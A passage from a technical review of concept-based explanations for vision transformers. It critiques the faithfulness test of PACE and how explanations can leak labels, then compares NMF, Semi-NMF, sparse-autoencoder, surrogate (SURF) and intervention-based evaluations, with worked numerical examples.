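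The paper has no test that removes or changes a concept to see whether the prediction changes too. PACE makes such a test possible because its internal classifier implies an effect for every concept. Suppose its weights for "albatross" are 6 for ocean, 2 for brown feathers and 0 for everything else, and that ocean makes up 40% of the patches, feathers 30% and everything else 30%. The albatross score is 6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.0. Without the ocean patches, feathers and everything else each make up half of the remaining patches, and the score falls to 1.0. A tester could drop the ocean tokens from the ViT's input and check whether its score for "albatross" falls by a similar amount.

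### The ViT's answer is an input to its explanation

PACE uses the ViT's predicted class even when it explains a new image. The faithfulness score therefore measures how well a classifier can recover a label from a list that the label helped to produce. This problem is more serious if the label strongly affects the list.

The direct effect can be very small because the update, as printed, divides the label term by the number of patches. If every weight in PACE's internal classifier lies between −1 and 1, as the paper's proof of its theorem assumes, the label terms of two concepts differ by at most 4. With 197 patches, the label term then changes the odds between the two concepts by at most about 2% in one update.

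The effect can build up, however, when two concepts fit the patches equally well, because each update shifts the image's mixture slightly and the next starts from the shifted mixture. If an image has 196 patches that each count once, the prior is 0.1 per concept and the effect is as large as the bound allows, the favoured concept's share rises from 50% to about 75% after 50 passes and 94% after 100. In this extreme case, only the label determines which of the two concepts is favoured. Wang and colleagues observed that larger numbers of concepts tend to produce redundant ones, so PACE could plausibly have learned near-duplicates, but nobody has shown that they are common among its 100 concepts.

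The bound on the weights may not hold in the software. With 200 classes and weights between −1 and 1, the highest probability that PACE's internal classifier can give to any class is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+199\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.036,$$

so the term that is supposed to make the explanation faithful could hardly do its job. Training would push the weights beyond the bound unless something stopped it. With weights of up to 50, a single update could multiply the odds by 2.8. The label term is thus either too weak to leak much directly or strong enough that the leak needs testing.

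### How explanations can encode the answer

Researchers have found explanations that encode the answer in the choice of pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, which trains one network to select the important pixels of an image and another to classify the image from that selection. When L2X could select only a single pixel, the second network still classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show a digit, so the selecting network had to recognise the digit itself and encode it in the pixel's position, which the classifying network had learned to decode.

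Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this into a definition. Let $e(x)$ be the set of inputs that the explanation selects from $x$, and let $x_v$ be the values in a particular set $v$. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\;e(x)=v)\neq q(y\mid x_v=a).$$

Knowing that the method chose these inputs gives more information about the label than knowing their values does. In one of their examples, a method explains a diagnosis of pneumonia by pointing to the patient's height and a diagnosis of a cold by pointing to hair colour. Anyone who knows this pattern can work out the diagnosis from the choice of input, although neither input is evidence for it.

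Retraining a classifier doesn't expose such codes. Puli and colleagues built images from photographs of cats and dogs. Each image has two animals and a square whose colour determines which animal sets the label. An explanation that shows only the relevant animal hides the role of the colour, yet it got the same ROAR score (0.69) as one that shows both the animal and the square.

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests explanations with a classifier trained on randomly masked inputs, so the classifier can't learn a particular method's code. It correctly scored the concealing explanation below the complete one (−0.41 against −0.34), but still scored it above an explanation that always shows the same animal (−0.61), which is uninformative but conceals nothing. Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding and ranks the concealing explanation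 last.

EVAL-X can also give a high score to an explanation built with no access to the prediction model beyond its labels. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes such explanations for film reviews. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cutoff for detecting a code.

These results don't prove that PACE encodes the label. PACE describes an image by a mixture of concepts rather than by selecting inputs, and Puli and colleagues left explanations with direct access to the label for future work. But an explanation can encode the label whenever the label influences the explanation and the evaluator can learn the encoding. PACE's test meets both conditions, because PACE uses the label to infer the mixtures and the logistic regression trains on them.

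Other explanation methods can also use the predicted class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that SHAP, LIME and many gradient methods compute their scores for a chosen class. When that class is the model's own prediction, the explanation still depends only on the input, so on average it can't predict the true label better than the full input does. But it can make the predicted class look more likely than the model's estimate by leaving out evidence against it. For example, the chance that a patient returns to hospital might be 55% given the full discharge note, but 80% given an explanation that drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain". In PACE's test, the target is the predicted class, so a copy of the input would be a perfect answer.

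### The missing control

The obvious control is to infer the mixtures without the label. *Supervised Topic Models* (Blei and McAuliffe, 2010) had already done this in a text model whose label step PACE shares. That model learns topics from documents with known labels, such as film reviews with star ratings. The labels encourage topics that separate "excellent" from "terrible", whereas ordinary topics might separate comedies from thrillers. But for a new review, the model infers the topics from the words alone and then predicts the rating.

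The same separation would suit PACE. Using the ViT's predictions to learn the concepts is legitimate because it directs them towards patterns that matter for the classes. Blei and McAuliffe note that their model can't reserve topics for the label alone, since the same topics have to account for the words. PACE's concepts likewise have to fit the embeddings, which limits how much they can encode the label. But if two concepts are nearly identical, they fit the embeddings equally well, and the label determines which one is chosen.

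A second control would give PACE a randomly chosen wrong label. Suppose the ViT predicts "albatross" but PACE is given "gull". If the logistic regression still recovers "albatross", the information came from the embeddings. If it returns "gull", the explanation reproduces the label PACE was given.

The logistic regression would have to be refitted on mixtures inferred without the label. Otherwise, accuracy might drop only because these mixtures differ from the ones used to fit it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows how much such retraining can matter for written explanations of features inside language models. A small network learned to predict from such an explanation where a feature would be active in a text. It kept only 12% of its score when the explanation was replaced with a blank, but it had never seen blanks in training. A network trained without any explanations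 reached 83% of the full score, so the first result overstates how much the explanation contributed.

If PACE's accuracy on CUB stayed near 0.56 in the label-free test, the objection about label access would largely disappear.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They prove that PACE's training objective $L$ satisfies

$$L\le I(e;\theta,\phi)+I(\hat y;\phi)+I(\phi;\phi')+C .$$

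Here $e$ stands for the embeddings, $\theta$ for the image's mixture, $\phi$ for the patches' concept probabilities, $\phi'$ for the same probabilities in the altered copy, $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $C$ for a constant. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is never negative. They conclude that maximising the objective is equivalent to maximising the three kinds of information, and that this makes PACE faithful.

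The inequality for the label term is true but almost uninformative, because it holds for every possible explanation, including one that gives all images the same mixture. $L_f$ is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, while mutual information is never negative. The printed proof also drops the part of $L_f$ that compares the predicted class with the others. The remaining part can't exceed 1 when the weights are at most 1, so a suitable constant makes the inequality hold whatever the explanation contains.

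A standard result supports a weaker claim. As *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains, Barber and Agakov derived a lower bound on mutual information in 2003. Applied to PACE, it is

$$I(\hat y;\phi)\ge H(\hat y)+\mathbb E[\log q(\hat y\mid\phi)],$$

where $H(\hat y)$ is the entropy of the predicted classes, a measure of how uncertain they are before anyone sees the explanation, and $q$ is PACE's internal classifier. The proof, which *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) sets out, needs only the fact that a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. The second term on the right is the average of $L_f$, apart from PACE's approximation. Training therefore raises a floor under the information, though the information itself may lie well above the floor and needn't rise with it.

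For 200 equally common classes, the entropy is 5.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the classifier's average log probability is −2, the explanation contains at least 3.3 nats about the prediction. But the paper's bound on the weights keeps the log probability at or below −3.3, so the guarantee is at most about 2.0 nats, roughly enough to narrow 200 species to 28. The 56% accuracy measured on CUB gives a higher minimum. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, it implies at least 2.3 nats if the predicted classes are about equally common.

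Even the better bound can't distinguish an explanation from a copy of the label, because a code that repeats the label has the highest possible mutual information with it, 5.3 nats in this example.

### Which vectors did PACE explain?

PACE may have included the class token as its 197th "patch". If that token's vector comes from the last layer, it gives information about the prediction a second route into the explanation, though its share of the mixture would be small unless the class token attends strongly to itself. Repeating the test without the class token would show whether it affects the result.

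The layer that the other embeddings come from also matters, because the ViT's classifier doesn't use the final patch outputs. The paper doesn't name the layer, and it described its code as forthcoming, so anyone reproducing the results should check both points in the code.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Four of the five rival methods normally produce heatmaps, which are poorly suited to this test because even an accurate heatmap may not identify the class. Wang and colleagues used adapted versions that produce 768 numbers per image, the length of an embedding, whereas a patch heatmap for ViT-Base has 196. They give little detail about the adaptation, so the scores don't show how ordinary heatmaps would perform.

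The choice of layer alone could change the result completely. Because the classifier is linear, the gradient of a class score with respect to the class token's final, normalised vector is the class's weight vector, which is identical for every image that the ViT assigns to that class. A logistic regression could recover every prediction from this gradient, so saliency would score 1.00 on all four datasets without providing any information about individual images beyond their predicted class. Saliency's 0.49 on CUB must therefore come from a different layer or a different summary of the gradients.

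CRAFT's scores, by contrast, are suspiciously low. On the three photographic datasets they are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00, no better than guessing, yet even a crude summary of a ViT's embeddings in 100 numbers should retain some information about the class. Wang and colleagues note that CRAFT needs separate training for each class, which may explain the scores. If concept 7 means "orange beak" for one species and "grey wing" for another, its value has no consistent meaning in a single logistic regression across all species, however good each species' own explanation is. CRAFT is also designed for non-negative activations, but a standard ViT's embeddings include negative values. The near-zero scores may therefore reflect how CRAFT was adapted to the test more than the quality of its concepts.

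A closer baseline would be an ordinary Gaussian mixture with 100 components, fitted to the same embeddings with the same attention weights but without the label or stability term. If it also scored about 0.56 on CUB, PACE's additions would contribute little to the score. The paper reports neither this comparison nor results for PACE with either term removed.

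## How do other concept explanations work, and how faithful are they?

CRAFT's near-zero scores in the comparison with PACE are weak evidence about concept explanations in general, partly because CRAFT isn't designed for the negative activations in ViTs. Other methods suit ViTs, and researchers now have stricter tests for them than checking whether an explanation recovers the predicted class.

### Three ways to describe one patch

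Clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders all learn a set of concept vectors from many embeddings. They then describe a single patch embedding $h$ by a list of strengths, one per concept. Clustering compares $h$ with the centre $\mu_k$ of every cluster and picks the nearest:

$$k(h)=\arg\min_k\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

The patch then counts fully as that concept and not at all as any other. (PACE softens this choice into probabilities.)

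Matrix factorisation describes $h$ as a sum of concepts instead. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) stacks many embeddings as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looks for two smaller matrices with $A\approx UW^{\top}$, where neither $U$ nor $W$ has a negative entry. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists one patch's strengths. For a new patch, $W$ stays fixed and the strengths are

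$$u(h)=\arg\min_{u\ge 0}\lVert h-Wu\rVert^2 .$$

NMF tends to find parts of objects because its concepts can add up but never cancel. CRAFT applies NMF repeatedly to split concepts into sub-concepts. It rates a concept's importance by how sensitive the class score is to the concept's strength.

A sparse autoencoder computes the strengths $z$ directly, without a search for each patch:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(h-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+c .$$

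ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $\hat h$ is the reconstructed embedding, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The strengths can't be negative, but the entries of the concept vectors (the columns of $W_d$) can be. There are usually many more concept vectors than embedding dimensions.

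The table shows each method applied to the embedding $(2,-1)$, with concept vectors chosen for illustration. Semi-NMF is a variant of NMF that allows negative numbers in the concept vectors.

| Method | Concept vectors | Strengths | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | (3, 0), (0, −2) | 1, 0 | (3, 0) |
| NMF | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Semi-NMF | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 2, 1 | (2, −1) |
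| Sparse autoencoder | (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | (2, −1) |

### Why non-negative parts don't fit a ViT

NMF cannot reproduce the −1 in this example with any choice of concept vectors, because a sum of non-negative numbers can get no closer to a negative entry than zero. The squared error is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the negative entries. If an embedding's entries are spread evenly around zero, NMF loses about half of the embedding's squared length, however many concepts it uses.

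Convolutional networks often avoid negative values because they apply ReLU, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) pointed out. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) attributes the negative values in transformers to GELU, a smooth function used in place of ReLU. But switching to ReLU wouldn't remove them, because each MLP multiplies the activation function's outputs by another matrix, with weights of both signs, before adding the result to the residual stream.

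Adding a constant to every embedding would make the numbers positive, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such preprocessing can distort the geometry of the embeddings. Semi-NMF avoids this. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses a version with a sparsity penalty,

$$v(h)=\arg\min_{v\ge 0}\lVert h-Uv\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1 ,$$

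where the columns of $U$ are the concept vectors. With $\lambda=1$, the strengths in the example fall from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, so the penalty understates both concepts. "Understanding Video Transformers" uses convex NMF instead, which makes each concept vector a weighted average of real embeddings.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF for ResNets and Semi-NMF for ViTs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Semi-NMF has matched sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but few systematic large-scale comparisons exist. A fair test of CRAFT's approach on a ViT would therefore replace its NMF step with Semi-NMF.

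### Turning one feature up or down

Han and colleagues found that the patches where a sparse autoencoder's feature is most active don't always contain the evidence for it. Examples of high activity can also fail to distinguish two features. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that are active on nearly the same regions, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

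Gu and colleagues change one feature and look at the result. If feature $k$ has strength $z_k$ and concept vector $w_k$, the edited embedding is

$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k .$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. The method adds this change to the original embedding $h$ because replacing $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction would also introduce the reconstruction's errors. It edits the patches that hold at least 80% of the feature's activity, just before the last layer. A separate decoder then turns the output into an image.

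To test whether the pictures help, they asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial vision-language model, which of two new images would activate a feature more. The test covered 1,000 features, with five pairs of images for each. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features of DINOv3, where guessing would score 50%.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird species (NABirds) | Car models | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
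| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activity | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same plus edited pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activity | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All images plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures help a little on birds and cars but lower accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary images in which the feature is inactive help much more and require no decoder. Many features remain hard to interpret, since the model picks the wrong bird image a quarter of the time even with all the evidence.

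This experiment tests what a feature means but not whether a prediction depends on it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that changes to patch features often don't connect directly to predictions. They therefore train a second autoencoder on the class token and use gradients to find the patch features that most affect a chosen class-token feature. Changing those patch features together alters the class-token feature, but the effect on the predicted class still needs testing.

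In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis and Li (2025) measured how sparse features affect CLIP's predictions. Amplifying the active features in its image encoder improved classification accuracy by up to 4.12% without labels. In a controlled experiment that amplified only selected features, the gain reached 21.44%. They conclude that the features most important for reconstructing an embedding may not be the most useful for prediction. A sparse autoencoder is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity, so a strongly active feature can still be irrelevant to the class.

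### Faithfulness as the loss of a surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness by how closely a simple surrogate reproduces the model's output from the explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies this definition to concepts. An explanation consists of concept strengths $P_k(h)$ and importances $\alpha_{i,k}$, one for each class $i$ and concept $k$. The surrogate multiplies them and adds up the results:

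$$\hat y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(h).$$

If the final layer takes several positions as input, the formula also sums over those positions.

The surrogate has no parameters to train and has the same form as the last layer of a classifier. Apart from a constant, that layer computes $y_i=h\cdot f_i$, where $f_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$. This dot product is the strength of $h$ in the direction of $f_i$ times the length of $f_i$. The model's own weights are therefore a perfect explanation under SURF, with one concept per class.

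Kumar and Ahuja measure errors over all $C$ classes in two ways:

$$\text{score error}=\frac1C\sum_i|y_i-\hat y_i|,\qquad \text{probability error}=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i| ,$$

where $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the probabilities after a softmax. They average both over the test images. The probability error always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to compare across models, but it gives little weight to unlikely classes. The score error counts every class equally but has no fixed scale.

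Earlier measures used more complicated surrogates. The surrogate for ICE, an NMF method that preceded CRAFT, reconstructs the embedding and feeds it to the model's last layer. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP trains a neural network with about a million parameters to do the reconstruction. Neither uses the concepts' importances, so an explanation could rank its concepts completely wrongly without lowering its score.

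*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of decision trees to predict how concept outputs change when parts of an image change. The ensemble accounted for 85% of the variation for one set of concepts. By Kumar and Ahuja's standard, this shows that a complicated function can predict the changes, but not that a reader could.

### A check with random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance, using a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. The perfect explanation consisted of the model's own weights. For the partly random explanation, they kept the concept directions and drew the importances at random, and for the fully random one, they drew both at random.

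| Explanation | Measure | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 0.000 |
| | ICE's surrogate | 100% | 0.000 |
| | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| | ICE's surrogate | 100% | 0.000 |
| | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Fully random | SURF | 1.3% | 0.883 |
| | ICE's surrogate | 3.3% | 0.882 |
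| | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 97.6% | 0.125 |

Only SURF got steadily worse as the explanation became more random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best on the random concepts, which shows how far training can make up for a meaningless explanation. Its failure on the perfect explanation (9.0%) is less informative because it reflects poor training. Unless the class weight vectors are linearly dependent, some set of weights would let the surrogate reproduce the model exactly.

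With random importances, SURF's surrogate still picks the same top class as the model in 97.5% of cases, although its probability error is 0.86. For example, a model that gives one class a score of 10 and 100 others a score of 0 assigns the first class a probability of 99.5%. If the wrong importances shrink the 10 to a 2, that class still comes first, but its probability falls to about 7%, a probability error of 0.93. PACE's faithfulness score measures only whether the top class matches, so it doesn't capture such errors.

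The check also shows that SURF doesn't measure interpretability. In the perfect explanation, the concept for "albatross" is the direction the model uses to recognise albatrosses. This reproduces every prediction but doesn't show whether the model relied on the bird's wings or the sea. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF together with a separate test of interpretability.

### No method passed

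Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, allowing each five concepts per output. MCD represents a concept as a multidimensional subspace instead of a single direction, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds concepts in image segments. CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition, another form of matrix factorisation. The last column shows the average difference between the surrogate's estimates and those of a ViT-Base that estimates people's ages from photographs.

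| Method | Same top class (ResNet-50) | Probability error (ResNet-50) | Error in years (ViT) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 3.67 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | – |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | – |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | – |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | – |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 32.6 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and its error rises to 0.567 on VGG11, an older convolutional network. CRAFT's explanations usually lead to the right class, but their probability error is almost as high as that of random concepts.

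The ViT's age estimates are off by 5.14 years on average, so a further discrepancy of 3.67 years is substantial. However, the sparse autoencoder could use only five concepts to reproduce the ViT's estimates. SURF has no threshold for calling an explanation faithful, so whether 3.67 years is too much depends on what the explanation is used for.

Part of the problem is that most of these methods learn a separate set of concepts for each class, using only images of that class. To calculate the score for "piano" on a photograph of a crocodile, the surrogate has to describe the crocodile with concepts learned from images of pianos. As the number of concepts grew, CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP barely improved or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off.

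Some of the differences between methods may also come from the scale of their importances. CRAFT's importances are sensitivities, which rank the concepts but aren't meant as weights in a sum. Kumar and Ahuja set the importances for MCD and HU-MCD themselves, using the model's weights, in a form that suits the linear surrogate. If CRAFT's importances were all too small by the same factor, its ranking would be unaffected but its probability error could be very large. Rescaling each method's importances by a single fitted number would show how much the scale matters.

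For ViTs, SURF's main limitation is that it applies only to the final layer, where the step from embedding to score is linear. If a ViT predicts from the class token, SURF can test concepts in that token's final vector but not in the patches. Patches affect the score only through at least one attention step and an MLP, which a linear surrogate can't reproduce. Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work.

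### Should testers delete concepts?

The alternative to a surrogate is to delete a concept and see whether the prediction changes. Kumar and Ahuja reject this for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting its strength to zero may leave traces of it or damage other concepts. Second, the edited embedding may be unlike any that the network produces from a real image, so the rest of the network may respond unpredictably, as it can to a photograph with blank patches.

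A small example shows how the two problems are connected. Let the direction for "water" be $(1,0)$ and the direction for "boat" be $(0.6,0.8)$, and let a concept's strength be the dot product of its direction with the embedding. The embedding $(1,1)$ has a water strength of 1 and a boat strength of 1.4. Subtracting the water part leaves $(0,1)$, which also lowers the boat strength to 0.8.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the strengths of the other concepts fixed. In this example, it gives $(0,1.75)$, which has no water and a boat strength of 1.4. But the second number is 75% larger than in the original, and perhaps larger than in any real image of a boat.

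Despite these problems, a test that never changes a concept can't show whether the model uses it. Suppose "water" and "bird" have the same strength $a$ in every test image. Importances of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 then all give a score of $3a$, so fitting a surrogate to the scores can't show which pair is right. But removing the water would lower the score by $3a$, 0 or $1.5a$, respectively. Canizales and colleagues use erasure because they want explanations that establish a causal link between concepts and predictions.

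Both arguments are sound, but they matter most in different layers. SURF works well at the final linear layer, where researchers can use the weights to calculate the effect of removing a concept, and where a linear function can't behave unpredictably on strange inputs. SURF doesn't apply in earlier layers, which contain the patch concepts of most ViTs, and intervention is the only direct test there of whether the model uses a concept.

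The quality of the edit strongly affects the result. In Bhattacharjee's experiment, realistic samples of a concept changed the captions far more often than copies of the concept's average did. Testers should therefore use replacements that resemble real embeddings and compare their effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

### An intervention that the ViT hardly noticed

An intervention can also fail because it comes too late in the network. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, discovered this with Language-Anchored Decomposition, a method that gives concepts names from the start. A language model proposes 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each location in the training images, which the method marks with a red circle. These scores form a fixed matrix $S$, and the method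 learns only the concept vectors:

$$\min_{W\ge0}\tfrac12\lVert A-SW^{\top}\rVert^2 .$$

Ordinary NMF learns both matrices, and a person names the concepts afterwards. For a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and finds the strengths with the same kind of search that NMF uses.

Akash and colleagues evaluated the concepts by inserting and deleting them in order of importance. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a high deletion score means that removing the top concepts destroys the prediction. On a ResNet-34, the method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. When they let the method learn the strengths as well, deletion fell to 0.507, so the phrases substantially affected which directions it found.

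On ViT-Base, the patch embeddings were edited before the last layer, and the rest of the network was then run. Insertion scored 0.98 but deletion only 0.02. Removing patch concepts barely affected the prediction because the class token had already collected information from the patches over eleven layers, and the edit left it unchanged.

This explanation also undermines Akash and colleagues' interpretation of the good insertion score as a sign that their concepts reconstruct the ViT's embeddings well. If the class token preserves the prediction when the concepts are missing, it will also preserve it when the reconstruction is poor. The method's non-negative concept vectors should in fact reconstruct a ViT's embeddings badly. The reconstruction error, or the effect of replacing the patches with random vectors, would be better evidence of reconstruction quality.

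The concept maps were diffuse too. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile. A few concepts based on colour or texture, such as a banana's "yellow peel", appeared in the right place. Akash and colleagues attribute the diffuse maps to attention mixing information across the image, which fits the evidence for leakage between patches. But the poor fit of non-negative vectors could also blur the maps, and repeating the experiment with Semi-NMF would help separate the two possible causes.

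None of this shows that the ViT ignores the patches. A better experiment would delete a concept from the patches in an early layer, so that the class token gathers its information from the edited patches. Akash and colleagues also recommend a deletion test designed around the class token, and they don't treat the ViT's score as comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Concepts with borrowed labels

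A post-hoc concept bottleneck freezes all but the last layer of a trained network, converts the network's embedding into scores for named concepts, and trains a new classifier on those scores. The new classifier replaces the old one, so the explanation describes a different model from the original.

Learning the concept scores requires labelled examples, which rarely exist for a given task, so researchers use another dataset or have a vision-language model supply the labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined whether the resulting concepts mean what their names suggest. They call a concept score faithful if it matches the true concept in the image, which is different from matching the model's reasoning.

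High accuracy doesn't guarantee faithfulness in this sense either. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, bottlenecks made of random directions classified images almost as accurately as bottlenecks made of the same number of named concepts. Random directions can preserve the information in an embedding, and the new classifier can use that information regardless of how the directions are labeled.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured faithfulness directly, using artificial images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class when the concepts are right. Guessing among the 36 classes would be correct about 3% of the time.

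| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier hides every failure. Random errors in a quarter of the labels do almost no harm, while the labels from other models do a great deal. The reason is visible in the gradient of the true training objective, evaluated at the solution that training on the borrowed labels finds:

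$$\nabla J\propto\mathbb E\bigl[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde c$ is the borrowed label, $c^*$ is the true label, $f(x)$ is the embedding, and $\otimes$ multiplies every label error by every entry of the embedding. Random errors are unrelated to the embedding, so the products average out to zero and the solution stays correct. But if the labelling model marks a boat in every picture of water, the errors correlate with the embedding's water signal, so the products don't cancel and the "boat" score partly measures water.

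Grounding DINO's 85% looks good because it includes concepts correctly reported as absent. The detector often missed concepts that were present, which the fixed rule depends on. Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the embedding. Grounding DINO ranks best of the three by that measure (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet the fixed rule almost always fails with its labels, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to which labels to use.

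These results also matter for Language-Anchored Decomposition, since CLIP supplies its initial concept maps. Akash and colleagues argue that the explained network suppresses concepts that don't fit its own evidence. But if CLIP marks "boat" wherever there is water, and the network represents water, the method could learn a useful water direction and label it "boat". Deleting that direction would change the prediction, so the deletion test would confirm that the direction matters but would not reveal that the label is wrong.

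Realistic test images with known concepts would help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points to a set of bird images in which single attributes have been swapped, but that set was designed for concept bottlenecks, not sparse autoencoders.

Some methods aren't meant to describe the network's reasoning. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) use a predicted label and separately predicted concepts to choose the best-supported rule from a list written by experts. A rule might identify a bee by its green head and lack of fuzzy hair. They state that the rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's internal process, so it shouldn't count as evidence of how the classifier recognised the bee, though it may teach a person to recognise one.

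### Which sets of concepts are enough?

A single importance score per concept can't show whether two concepts are alternatives or work only together. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when kept, no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from them without losing that property.

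Suppose either "water" or "webbed feet" is enough for a model to predict "waterbird". Each concept is then an abductive explanation by itself, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. If the model instead needs both concepts, the only abductive explanation contains both, and each concept alone is a contrastive explanation.

Checking an abductive explanation in full would require erasing every possible combination of the concepts outside it. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They then need to check only the case where all the concepts outside the explanation are erased.

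The assumption fails when a concept counts against the class. For example, a model might predict "waterbird" for any score above zero, where water adds 2, a bill adds 2 and forest subtracts 3. All three together give 1, so the model predicts "waterbird". Water alone gives 2, so it passes the single check. But water and forest together give −1, so water isn't enough by the full definition, and the correct set is water and bill. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that the assumption holds for their models, but it should be checked wherever concepts are likely to count against the class.

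The tests covered CLIP, a ResNet-18 and a VGG19, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images of a given kind, such as correctly classified cars. This is less impressive because a single image can have thousands of valid explanations to choose from. For images of lakes that VGG19 misclassified as pasture, one search found an average of about 10,000 abductive explanations per image.

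The results also depend on how the concepts are erased, as one would expect from Kumar and Ahuja's objection. For cars that the ResNet-18 classified correctly, the same search strategy found an average of 1,602, 167 or 56 contrastive explanations per image, depending on which of three erasure methods it used. On VGG19, one of those methods often changed the prediction just by reconstructing the embedding, before erasing anything, so Canizales and colleagues dropped it for that network.

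Some of the most common explanations were odd. For CLIP's predictions of "ship", one combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and "fairy" was enough to explain predictions for satellite images of farmland. The model might use strange evidence, but the names could also be wrong, because they come from CLIP's text encoder. Erasing the "sausage" direction can change a prediction even if that direction has nothing to do with sausages. The other two networks also need a linear map to translate between their embeddings and CLIP's, which Canizales and colleagues suspect contributes to VGG19's less plausible results.

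## Do explanations hold up on altered images and in medical use?

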